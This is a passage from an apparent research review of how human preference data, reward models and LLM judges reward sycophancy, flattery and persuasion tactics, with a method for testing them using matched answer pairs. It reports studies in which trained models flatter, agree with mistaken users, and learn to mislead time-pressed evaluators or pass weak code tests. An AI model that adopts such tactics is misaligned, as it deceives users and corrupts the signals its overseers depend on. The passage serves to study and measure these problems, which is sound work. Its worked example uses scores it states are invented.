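Annotators in Arena and Community Alignment disliked unfair criticism much more than they liked undeserved agreement. It is reasonable to reject an answer that wrongly contradicts you, but a reward model trained on such choices could still learn to penalize contradiction in general. The assistant would then hold back from correcting users who are badly mistaken.

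In these results, much of the preference for agreement is a preference for correct answers, which weakens the claim that annotators like being flattered and RLHF trains models to flatter. But the data could still teach a reward model to favor agreement when the user is wrong. Arena voters did reward agreement with bad moral claims. Reward models are also trained only on which answer won, with no label for whether the user was right. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, "agree with the user" is an easy rule that predicts most choices well, and the model may apply it to users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on these preferences, so how often it happens is still unknown.

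### Feelings, hints and premises

Much of what people ask assistants has no right answer to grade against. Someone who wonders whether to confront a friend makes few claims that a grader can check. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, approach such questions through the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of ourselves that we want others to accept. An assistant can protect the user's face by affirming it or by avoiding anything that might threaten it. They had GPT-4o judge three habits:

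- validation, such as "You're right to feel this way"
- indirectness, meaning vague suggestions where the answer could give clear guidance
- framing, meaning that the answer accepts the user's assumptions without question

They then compared preferred and rejected answers in 1,445 pairs about personal advice, drawn from three datasets including PRISM, and in 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Habit | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
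|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

Validation and indirectness were significantly more common in the preferred answers, by one to six points. Framing, which means accepting a doubtful premise, was not significantly more or less common. It is the habit closest to what the Meta team calls inappropriate agreement. Annotators showed little overall preference for either, but they slightly favored a gentle manner.

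The result for indirectness seems to conflict with the evidence that annotators, including those for HH-RLHF, dislike hedging, probably because the researchers counted different things. "You might consider talking to her" is indirect but still offers a suggestion, and it doesn't admit ignorance as "I'm not sure" does.

Researchers disagree about whether validation should count as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a later method for evaluating sycophancy over several turns of conversation, criticizes *ELEPHANT* for scoring warmth as a fault. *FIGS* tested deliberately cold replies, written to keep all three *ELEPHANT* scores as low as possible. The replies passed *ELEPHANT*'s scorers, but most failed a separate check for a suitable amount of validation. Telling a grieving user "that must be very hard" does not mislead them. A five-point preference for validating answers to personal questions may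 therefore be mostly a preference for ordinary kindness.

### Sycophancy that was there already

These preferences are modest, so it is unclear where assistants' sycophancy comes from. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first test checked whether the model would abandon correct answers to mathematical and medical questions when challenged. The second measured how often it sided with the user's stated opinions. The third was *ELEPHANT*.

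All three models were about as sycophantic after fine-tuning on example answers as they were after the preference training that followed. On every test, each model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On *ELEPHANT*, SmolLM3's score rose from 41.2% to 76.6% with fine-tuning, then fell to 74.2% with preference training.

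So the annotators who compare answers can't be the main source of sycophancy in these models. They could still contribute indirectly, because developers often fine-tune on example answers from other language models, which may have become sycophantic through training on preference data. The three developers also used DPO or a similar method, so the experiment doesn't cover RLHF with a separate reward model, where training can amplify a small bias more.

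### Advice that takes the user's side

Preference datasets record quick choices between answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead studied what happens when people read a sycophantic answer and think about it. Their three experiments had 2,405 participants.

In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from Reddit, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read one AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

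People who got the supportive version felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28%, 21% and 10%. Yet they thought better of the AI. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), covers one of the imagined-dispute experiments and the live chats, and gives these increases over the critical version:

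| Rating of the AI | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in its competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The two columns are nearly the same. People who imagined being the person whose behaviour was at issue rated agreement about as highly as people who were actually in that position. This matters for preference data because annotators often judge answers to somebody else's question. HH-RLHF annotators were similarly told to choose as if the request were their own.

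The live chats, however, compared the supportive chatbot with one instructed to find the person's conduct unacceptable. Some of the difference in ratings must come from dislike of being condemned, and a balanced chatbot might have been rated as highly as the supportive one. Each participant also rated only one chatbot. Someone who could compare the two might notice that the supportive one was too kind.

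People didn't notice the sycophancy unaided, and they used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the sycophantic chatbot as for the critical one. This makes agreement unusual among the compliance tactics, since many people will recognise a countdown or an unearned compliment as a tactic, but few will be suspicious of a reply that calls their behaviour understandable.

A chatbot can agree with users without praising them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, with a chatbot supplying further examples after each guess. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Of those given random even numbers, 29.5% found it. Only 5.9% did with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, fewer than the 11.8% who did with a chatbot told to make them feel intelligent and correct. An example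 that fits the user's theory confirms it, and an annotator who compares two such examples has no obvious reason to object to either.

### Praise

There is much less evidence about compliments than about agreement. The Meta grader covers praise for the user's plans and work, and the gaps depend on whether the praise is deserved. For valid claims about the user's own actions or work, the gaps range from +3.1 to +15.1 points. For unverifiable claims, they fall to +8.6 in HH-RLHF, +7.9 in Arena and −1.5 in Community Alignment. But these figures measure how answers treat a claim, and an answer can endorse a plan without complimenting the person who made it.

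Praise such as "What a thoughtful question" endorses no claim, so an assistant can add it to a correct answer without making the answer less correct. A grader that looks for false agreement would therefore miss it, even if every answer began that way. The closest thing to a test of such openers is Movva and colleagues' feature for affirmation or good wishes, which had no effect on choices in HH-RLHF, though the feature may have mixed welcome remarks with irritating ones.

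### Warm and lively answers

Arena voters strongly favour an informal, expressive style, so a developer who wants to do well in the Arena has a reason to give its models that style.

In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in the Arena. It reached second place, and readers remarked on its chatty answers and many emojis. The public version ranked far lower. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised for human preference, and they published more than 2,000 of its contests. In an early analysis, they identified style and tone as an important factor in the votes.

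The episode shows that a developer can gain a lot by tuning a model to voters' tastes. It is unclear how much of the gain came from friendliness or emojis, because the experimental model's answers were also long and heavily formatted, and Arena voters reward headings and lists too.

Cheng and colleagues separated tone from content more cleanly. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, they wrote each verdict in two styles, warm and personal or neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends. It did affect their opinion of the AI. Warmth increased moral trust and willingness to return more when the reply criticised the user than when it took the user's side. The effects were modest, but they suggest that a friendly tone can make a correction easier to accept. Learning warmth alone from annotators might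 therefore not make an assistant a worse adviser.

Training a model to be warm may also make it more likely to agree with users, though. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five language models on answers that another model had rewritten to sound warmer. They instructed that model to preserve every factual detail, so the rewriting did not make the training examples less accurate. The warm models still had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models. They gave more wrong answers to factual questions and worse medical advice, and they were more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

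This experiment involved no annotators and no reward model, so it didn't measure how much people like warmth. It does suggest that rewarding kindness could make an assistant less truthful, even if annotators never chose a false answer. Besides a pleasant tone, the rewriting instructions asked the model to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and use an inclusive "we", which comes close to an appeal to unity. The accuracy figures don't show which of these lowered accuracy.

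## Testing a reward model with matched pairs of answers

Annotators' choices provide little evidence about scarcity, reciprocity or unity, because few of the answers they compared contain those tactics. But a reward model can score any text, so a tester can write answers that use them and check whether adding "this price ends on Friday" raises the score. The result shows whether the reward model rewards the tactic, but not where that tendency came from.

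The test needs matched pairs, which are pairs of answers that have the same content but differ in one feature. Answers taken from a dataset rarely match that closely.

### Writing and scoring the pairs

A basic test has five steps:

1. Collect a few hundred questions of the kind users ask. For each one, write a correct plain answer and another with a definite mistake.
2. Copy each answer and add a sentence that uses one tactic. Leave the facts and formatting alone.
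3. Make another copy with a control sentence in the same place. It should be as long as the tactic sentence but contain no tactic and no new information.
4. Score every version with the reward model.
5. Subtract the control version's score from the tactic version's score and average the gaps, separately for correct and incorrect answers.

The effect of a tactic is then

average of [ r(question, answer + tactic) − r(question, answer + control) ]

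Both versions contain the same plain answer, so its quality largely cancels out in the difference between their scores. Incorrect answers need their own average because the main danger is that a wrong answer with the tactic will outscore a correct one without it. If the correct answer would normally lead by 0.3 points, a tactic that adds 0.5 points to the wrong answer's score reverses the order.

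Each tactic needs several wordings, since a reward model might respond to the word "leading" rather than to the appeal to experts. The tactic's position in the answer should vary too, because annotators give undue weight to how an answer begins. Some tactics also need a suitable question, since an assistant can't hold users to an earlier statement if they haven't made one.

A language model can write the versions, but someone has to check them. *Can LLMs be Scammed?* (2024) tested whether language models fall for scams, using scenarios that GPT-4 rewrote once for each of Cialdini's original six principles. The "reciprocity" version of a Ponzi scheme calls the reader a "valued attendee" and offers an "exclusive opportunity". That sounds more like liking and scarcity than reciprocity, since nobody does the reader a favour. A labeller who doesn't know which tactic each sentence is meant to contain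 would catch mistakes like this.

### A worked example

Suppose a parent writes, "My family photographs matter to me. Is one external drive enough?" The plain answer is "No. Any drive can fail without warning, so keep a second copy in another building." Each sentence added to this answer below has ten words. The sentences and scores are invented, and each score stands for an average over 200 similar questions.

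| Version | Added sentence | Score | Change from plain answer | Change from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | None | 1.00 | – | – |
| Control | "So the thing to do is make a second copy." | 1.45 | +0.45 | – |
| Authority | "Leading experts agree that you should make a second copy." | 1.50 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Social proof | "Nearly everyone these days has already made a second copy." | 1.30 | +0.30 | −0.15 |
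| Liking | "Someone as thoughtful as you will make a second copy." | 1.75 | +0.75 | +0.30 |
| Scarcity | "Time is running out, so make a second copy tonight." | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| Reciprocity | "I worked hard on this, so make a second copy." | 0.85 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Commitment | "You said they matter, so now make a second copy." | 1.15 | +0.15 | −0.30 |
| Unity | "We parents look after our own: make a second copy." | 1.40 | +0.40 | −0.05 |

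The answer that mentions experts scores half a point higher than the plain answer, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means winning 62% of comparisons. But adding the control sentence, which only repeats the advice, raises the score by 0.45 points. The mention of experts accounts for only the remaining 0.05, or a 51% chance of winning against the control answer. Without the control, the tester would have attributed the whole half point to authority, when most of it was a reward for length.

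The mistake can also go the other way. If a reward model subtracted 0.45 points for any extra sentence, an answer that mentions experts might score 0.15 below the plain one. That would look like a penalty for authority, even though mentioning experts raised the score by 0.30 compared with the control.

The control isn't perfectly neutral either. A reward model that penalises repetition would give this control a lower score, which would make every tactic appear to raise the score more than it does. Using two or three kinds of control sentence shows how much the results depend on the choice of control.

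The gap also varies from question to question. If its standard deviation is one point, the 95% margin of error for 200 questions is 1.96 / √200, or about 0.14. The effect for liking is then clearly above zero, while those for authority and unity could easily be chance. Estimating an effect to within 0.05 points would take more than 1,500 questions. That is far easier than collecting millions of human comparisons, because the reward model does the scoring. Even if none of the seven tactics has any effect, there is about a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) that at least one will pass the usual 5% test, so any surprising result is worth repeating on fresh questions.

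Reward models score on different scales, so a half-point bonus can matter more in one than in another. Fein and colleagues report the average score gap between better and worse answers in the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The gap is 10.68 points for an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork and 2.81 points for one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). A half-point bonus is about 5% of the first gap but 18% of the second. Testers comparing reward models should therefore divide each effect by that model's average gap between better and worse answers.

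### Length, hedging and agreement

Length can push scores in either direction. Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and compared wrong answers with short and long correct ones. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the short correct ones 171, and the long correct ones, which a language model had padded, 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher than the wrong one.

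| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Ai2 Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The OpenAssistant model, the oldest of the five, did no better than chance except when the correct answers were longer, so its 83.7% score reflects a preference for length rather than correct mathematics. The other four did worse when the correct answers were longer, by 7.5 to 25 points. Their developers had tried to remove the usual preference for long answers and apparently overcorrected.

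Even so, a tester can't just look up a model's length bias and subtract it. On the more varied answers in RewardBench 2, longer answers tended to score higher with all five models, perhaps because they were often better. A control sentence measures the effect of length on the tester's own questions. That effect should be much smaller for ten words than for 300.

The last column shows the result of a correction that needs no retraining. Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the answer as a list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists for long answers and for short ones, and took the difference as a direction, p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every answer:

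corrected h = h − (p · h)p

The score can no longer depend on anything along p. For the four newer models, accuracy on short answers changed by less than a percentage point.

The researchers used the same method on the hedging penalty described earlier. The table below gives the accuracy each model lost when the correct answer was hedged, averaged over four sets of questions. The last column is from a separate test and shows how often the reward model favoured a wrong answer that the user's message had suggested.

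| Reward model | Accuracy lost to hedging | Accuracy lost, after correction | Favoured the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points | 23.7% |
| Ai2 Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points | 30.8% |

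The correction removes nearly all of the penalty for hedging, but it also weakens the model's preference for direct answers when they are better. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B originally scored a direct correct answer above a hedged one 99.5% of the time when it could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. After the correction, it did so only 62.7% of the time.

The hedging test has no control phrase. The hedge adds seven words to a very short answer, and the newer models penalised extra words in the mathematics test. Adding "Having read the question, I can say" to the direct answer would show how much of the penalty is for length, because that phrase is just as long as the hedge but expresses no doubt. The penalty also isn't universal, since the Ai2 model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time on one set of questions.

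Testing whether reward models favour agreement requires a different design, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user wrote. The researchers kept the answers the same and changed the question, adding "I think the answer is" and a suggestion. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. These figures cover only questions for which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, so an inability to identify the correct answer can't explain the result.

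This preference was much harder to remove. On questions from BIG-Bench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the correction cut the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B gave in to wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model had been wrong and the user was right, its rate of accepting the user's answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The reward model evidently uses the user's opinion as information, so removing that opinion's influence makes it worse at judging some answers.

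### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

Adding one sentence can't make a whole answer technical or vague. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice. The first rewrite added a feature, for example by filling the answer with technical terms. The second removed that feature from the first rewrite, and the researchers compared the two.

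They left the original answer out of the comparison because rewriting can change other things, such as grammar, which would have given one side an unfair advantage. Using the same writer for both answers also matters because Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to give slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembles the writing of particular language models.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, with 100 questions for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The reward models scored the version with jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, but people preferred it in only 20.9%. For answers that said the same thing at greater length, the figures were 60.1% and 33.7%.

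A rate of 47.5% is close to an even split, so without the human judgements a tester might have concluded that the reward models had no problem with jargon. The averages also understate the disagreement on individual pairs. The models and people disagreed on over 50% of pairs, compared with the roughly 48% that the two rates would produce if their choices were unrelated. The models' scores therefore gave no useful clue to which of these answers people would prefer.

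The training data may partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators preferred the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Jargon in ordinary answers probably often comes with real knowledge, and annotators may have been rewarding the knowledge. In the matched pairs, jargon mostly makes the answer harder to read. One example turns a remark about healthy blood pressure into "hemodynamic homeostasis". The reward models seem to have learned their tolerance for jargon from answers in which it was a reasonable sign of quality.

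Bharadwaj and colleagues say their reward models amplify patterns in the training data. Jargon doesn't fit that description very well, because the models chose it slightly less often in the matched pairs than annotators had in the training sample. The gap between the models' choices and people's choices is stronger evidence of a problem.

The reward models also scored the vague answer higher than the specific one about 61% of the time. The vague answers touched on many aspects of a topic without explaining any, while the specific ones covered one aspect in depth. The scores seem to depend on how many points an answer makes, much as less involved readers' judgements do. The comparison with human judgements is weaker here because the questions were about language research and the three judges were the researchers themselves.

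With flattery, by contrast, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, though they disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of individual pairs. Three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced annotators with these judges could therefore introduce a preference for flattery that the annotators didn't have.

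The test doesn't show which kind of flattery mattered. GPT-4o was told to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language, and an example in the paper also praises an "insightful question", so the test mixes agreement with compliments. The flattering rewrites could also easily be longer, since GPT-4o was told to keep length equal only in the vagueness test. A control sentence would separate out the effect of length, and a version that praises the user while disagreeing would separate compliments from agreement.

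### Scoring single words

Matched pairs only test the tactics and wordings that someone thinks of. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

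The reward models differed widely, even when they came from the same developer. One gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and another to "freedom". Differences in their base language models explained part of this variation, beyond what their RewardBench scores explained. A result for one reward model may therefore not hold for another.

Christian and colleagues also found that reward models overvalued common words. In a matched pair, an answer that says "experts" might therefore score higher than one that says "specialists" simply because "experts" is the more common word. This is another reason to use several wordings.

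The study didn't test any compliance tactic, and a single word could hardly contain one. "UNITY" was among the highest-scoring answers for one model. That doesn't suggest the model would reward telling a user "we parents stick together", because naming unity as a great thing is different from appealing to it.

### Majorities and authorities in front of LLM judges

Researchers have run more tests of this kind on LLM judges than on reward models, particularly for social proof and authority. Ye and colleagues added a line to the judge's instructions stating, for example, that 90% of people believed one of the answers was better. The table shows how often the six judges kept their verdict with this line added, and how much lower that rate was than when they were asked again without it.

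| Judge | Same verdict after the majority claim | Drop from a plain repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 61.0% | 30.5 points |
| ChatGPT | 68.8% | 21.8 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.8% | 21.8 points |
| GLM-4 | 69.0% | 19.4 points |
| Qwen2 | 71.0% | 19.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 13.4 points |

Claude 3.5 was the most affected by the majority claim, although fake references had hardly affected it, so a judge that resists one tactic can still be vulnerable to another. The size of the claimed majority made little difference overall.

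As with the fake references, some of the changed verdicts may have gone against the favoured answer. The claim was also in the judge's instructions, where an assistant can't normally write, so a judge might reasonably take it as information from the person running the test. A line in the answer itself, such as "Most people have switched to a paid service", is a different kind of claim and could have a different effect.

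In a newer study, *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) did record the direction. They had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10 with and without various cues, such as a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful, or a plausible academic citation. The table shows the average changes in score for one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, calculated from its results on nine sets of questions.

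| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Authority | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Claim about careful revision | +0.78 | −0.57 |

The favourable majority note lowered the score, and the favourable authority cue barely changed it. Unfavourable versions of both clearly lowered it. The judge's scores were therefore sensitive to social proof and authority, but an assistant trained on them would mainly learn to avoid signs of disapproval, not to use either tactic.

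All seven judges lowered scores for unfavourable cues more than they raised them for favourable ones. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). The gains were only 0.02 to 0.24 points, even when Xu and colleagues averaged just the five favourable cues that tended to raise scores. However, the figures for individual cues come from one small model, so a stronger judge might respond differently when told that a majority favours an answer.

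The exception in the table is a statement that the response had been "carefully revised and professionally refined". Adding it raised the score by more than three quarters of a point, though the rest of the answer stayed the same. The statement doesn't use one of Cialdini's principles, but "professionally" hints at a credential. An assistant could easily write this about its own work, which makes it a more realistic risk than a made-up survey of reviewers.

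Hwang, Lee and colleagues found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) that persuasive additions can also raise LLM judges' scores for wrong answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues found that the amount of rhetoric didn't predict how far judges shifted.

### The missing test

A search found no published test of all seven principles on reward models. The studies above cover parts of two, authority and liking. They test hedging and jargon, which are related to authority but aren't appeals to an expert, and flattery and agreement, which are part of liking. None of them gives a reward model otherwise identical answers with and without a false deadline, a reminder of a favour or a claim that everyone else has already agreed. Results from LLM judges can't replace such tests, because the flattery test shows that judges and reward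 models can respond very differently to the same pairs.

The full experiment would be fairly small. With 300 questions, a correct and an incorrect answer to each, and five wordings for each of the seven tactics and the control, there would be 24,000 answers to score. An open reward model could easily score that many, but commercial developers rarely let outsiders test their reward models.

Human judgements would cost more but are worth collecting, because a reward model that matches people's preferences needs a different remedy from one that exaggerates them. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid participants a dollar per judgement. At that rate, three judgements on each of 100 pairs would cost $300 per tactic, or $2,100 for all seven.

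## Training against the reward: which tactics grow

A matched pair shows how many points a tactic adds to one answer. Training applies that advantage repeatedly, so an extra half point for "experts agree" can make a phrase the assistant rarely used appear in most of its answers. How far a tactic spreads depends on its reward, how common it was at the start and how hard the developer trains.

The evidence spans six kinds of reward, from a commercial reward model to measured changes in people's political opinions. The main results cover agreement and flattery well, but appeals to group identity only a little. None includes counts, before and after training, of false deadlines, reminders of favours, appeals to past commitments or claims that everyone else agrees.

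### From a small advantage to a habit

If training finds the best possible balance between a high score and the price of drift, β, each answer's new probability is proportional to

starting probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose two answers to the same question differ only in that one contains a tactic worth Δ points. Dividing one probability by the other cancels everything the answers share. If answers with the tactic are otherwise just like those without it, this gives

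odds after training = odds before training × exp(Δ / β)

The odds are the share of answers with the tactic divided by the share without it. With Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(5), or about 148. A tactic that the starting model used in 1% of its answers has odds of 1 to 99. Training raises them to 148 to 99, which is about 60% of answers. A tactic that started in 0.01% of answers rises to about 1.5%, and one that the model never used stays at zero.

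The growth is so large because a low β compounds the annotators' preference. Annotators who choose the tactic 62% of the time favour it by odds of about 1.65 to 1. Training would multiply the tactic's odds by 1.65 at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it multiplies them by 1.65 to the tenth power.

The table uses β = 0.1. Its 56% row matches the preference in HH-RLHF for the strongest single feature that Sharma and colleagues found, and its 59% row matches the preference in that dataset for the more agreeable answer.

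| Annotators choose the tactic | Advantage Δ | Odds multiplied by | Share after training, from 1% | Share after training, from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | −0.5 | 0.007 | 0.007% | 0.00007% |
| 51% | 0.05 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 0.016% |
| 56% | 0.24 | 11 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 59% | 0.36 | 37 | 27% | 0.4% |
| 62% | 0.5 | 148 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 73% | 1.0 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 69% |

Reward models score on different scales, so the effect of a β of 0.1 depends on the model. Doubling both β and every score would leave the table unchanged.

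The formula also assumes that an answer either has the tactic or doesn't, that all else is equal and that training runs to completion. None of these assumptions holds exactly. An answer can contain two appeals to experts, or a weak one. Answers with a false deadline may be worse in other ways, and if that lowers their reward by half a point, the advantage disappears. Training usually stops early, and it can reinforce only what the model writes. If a tactic starts out in one of every 10,000 answers, a run that samples 100,000 answers would include it about ten times at that rate, so the predicted rise to 1.5% might never happen.

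Shapira and colleagues derive a version that doesn't need all else to be equal. The odds of an answer using the tactic are multiplied by the average of exp(score / β) over answers with the tactic, divided by the same average over answers without it. (The β here is the inverse of theirs, which stands for training pressure.) When β is low, very high scores dominate these averages, so a tactic can spread even if it usually loses points.

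Suppose plain answers all score zero. Urgency lowers an answer's score by 0.2 points in 19 cases out of 20, but in the other case the wording happens to work and raises the score by 0.5. The average effect is a loss of 0.165 points. At β = 1, the odds of urgency fall by about 14%. At β = 0.1, they rise more than sevenfold, and nearly all the remaining urgent answers use the wording that works. A tester who reports only a tactic's average effect would miss this risk, so the best-scoring wording is worth reporting too.

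Best-of-N sampling can only choose from the candidates it generates, which limits how common a tactic can become. With 12 candidates, a tactic found in 1% of answers can reach 11% at most, and one found in 0.01% can reach only about 0.12%. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because when training makes a tactic slightly more common, the model produces more examples of it to reward.

### Claude 2's reward model

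Sharma and colleagues could test a commercial reward model, the one Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. Outsiders have rarely had such a close look at the link between a company's reward and its assistant's behaviour. The researchers tracked three sycophantic habits:

- giving kinder feedback on an argument when the user says they like it
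- changing a factual answer to suit the user's guess
- repeating the user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet

For best-of-N sampling, an older Claude model generated 32 answers per question, and the reward model chose the best from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 32. When it had more candidates to choose from, the chosen answer was less likely to follow the user's guess or repeat the user's mistake. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, kinder feedback and repetition of the user's mistakes became more common.

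The same reward model thus reduced the repetition of mistakes in one procedure and increased it in the other. The procedures started from different models and used different questions, either of which could matter, but Sharma and colleagues did not determine the cause. They also noted that the assistant was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which fits Yang and colleagues' later finding that much of the sycophancy predates preference training.

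A reward model can still be biased toward sycophancy even when sycophancy falls during training. The researchers made a second version of the reward model by adding a user request for truthful answers before each conversation. Best-of-N sampling with this version consistently selected less sycophantic answers than the original did from the same candidates, so better answers had been available.

The difference became large on hard questions. In a test with 266 common misconceptions, the researchers told a model to agree with the user convincingly, generated 4,096 answers to each misconception and kept the best one. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, the selected answer still endorsed about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, presumably because none of the answers was truthful. With Claude 2's reward model, the figure was about 75%.

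The reward model also scored convincing agreement with a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure calls for caution because the bare corrections gave no reasons, while a closely related reward model had picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than agreement, though on the hardest misconceptions agreement still scored higher 45% of the time. An assistant may therefore have to explain its disagreement well to be rewarded for it.

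Shapira and colleagues offer a possible reason for such mixed results. For each question in which the user made a mistaken suggestion, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The overall result can therefore depend heavily on which questions a developer or tester uses.

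A model was more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it, even though the reward favoured correcting the user on most questions. A few very high-scoring agreeable answers could produce that result, as in the urgency example, but so could the limits of real training, since the theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. The scored answers were also written on request, and an assistant's spontaneous agreement may be less polished.

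Both studies test the liking principle, mainly through agreement. The feedback measure comes closer to testing praise, because it concerns work the user likes or wrote. Neither study tests the other six principles.

### Approval without accuracy

Ordinary preference data makes it hard to tell whether approval rises because answers are better or because they are more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) separated the two by using tasks with known solutions. Its small models are now outdated, but the design is still useful.

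The researchers trained models on two tasks, using three rewards. In the first task, models answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for their choice. One reward model for this task had learned from people who judged such arguments without a time limit, and another from Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, models wrote programs and were rewarded for code that passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people checking code mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

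New evaluators then judged the models' work. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judges without a time limit | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
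| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up performing worse than chance. Their error rate also rose much more than their approval rate, so they were rejecting more correct answers as well as accepting more wrong ones. Training had made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, rather than just making all answers more convincing.

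The annotators whose preferences trained this reward model had as much time as they wanted, so hurried annotation doesn't explain the result. Only the people who judged the finished models had a time limit. A developer who collects careful preferences could therefore still end up with an assistant that misleads people who are in a hurry.

The most informative comparison replaced the flawed rewards with a correct one, given only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. Accuracy then improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. Evaluators approved far fewer additional wrong answers than under the original rewards. On the reading task they often chose "not sure", because the reward had trained the model to pick the right option but not to explain it well. So the misleading answers depended heavily on the gap between what the reward measured and what was true, not on reinforcement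 learning alone.

Wen and colleagues didn't label any of the seven principles, so their percentages can't show whether authority or any other tactic grew. Their results do show that approval ratings can't serve as the test of a finished model, because the same weakness can inflate both the reward and the evaluation.

### A judge with a rubric

An LLM judge may reward agreement because its rubric emphasises a value that sounds harmless. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, changing only the judge's rubric between them. They started with 3,602 values that language models express in real conversations and picked 20 that seemed especially likely to favour sycophancy, including empathy, courtesy and supportiveness. Each value had one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite.

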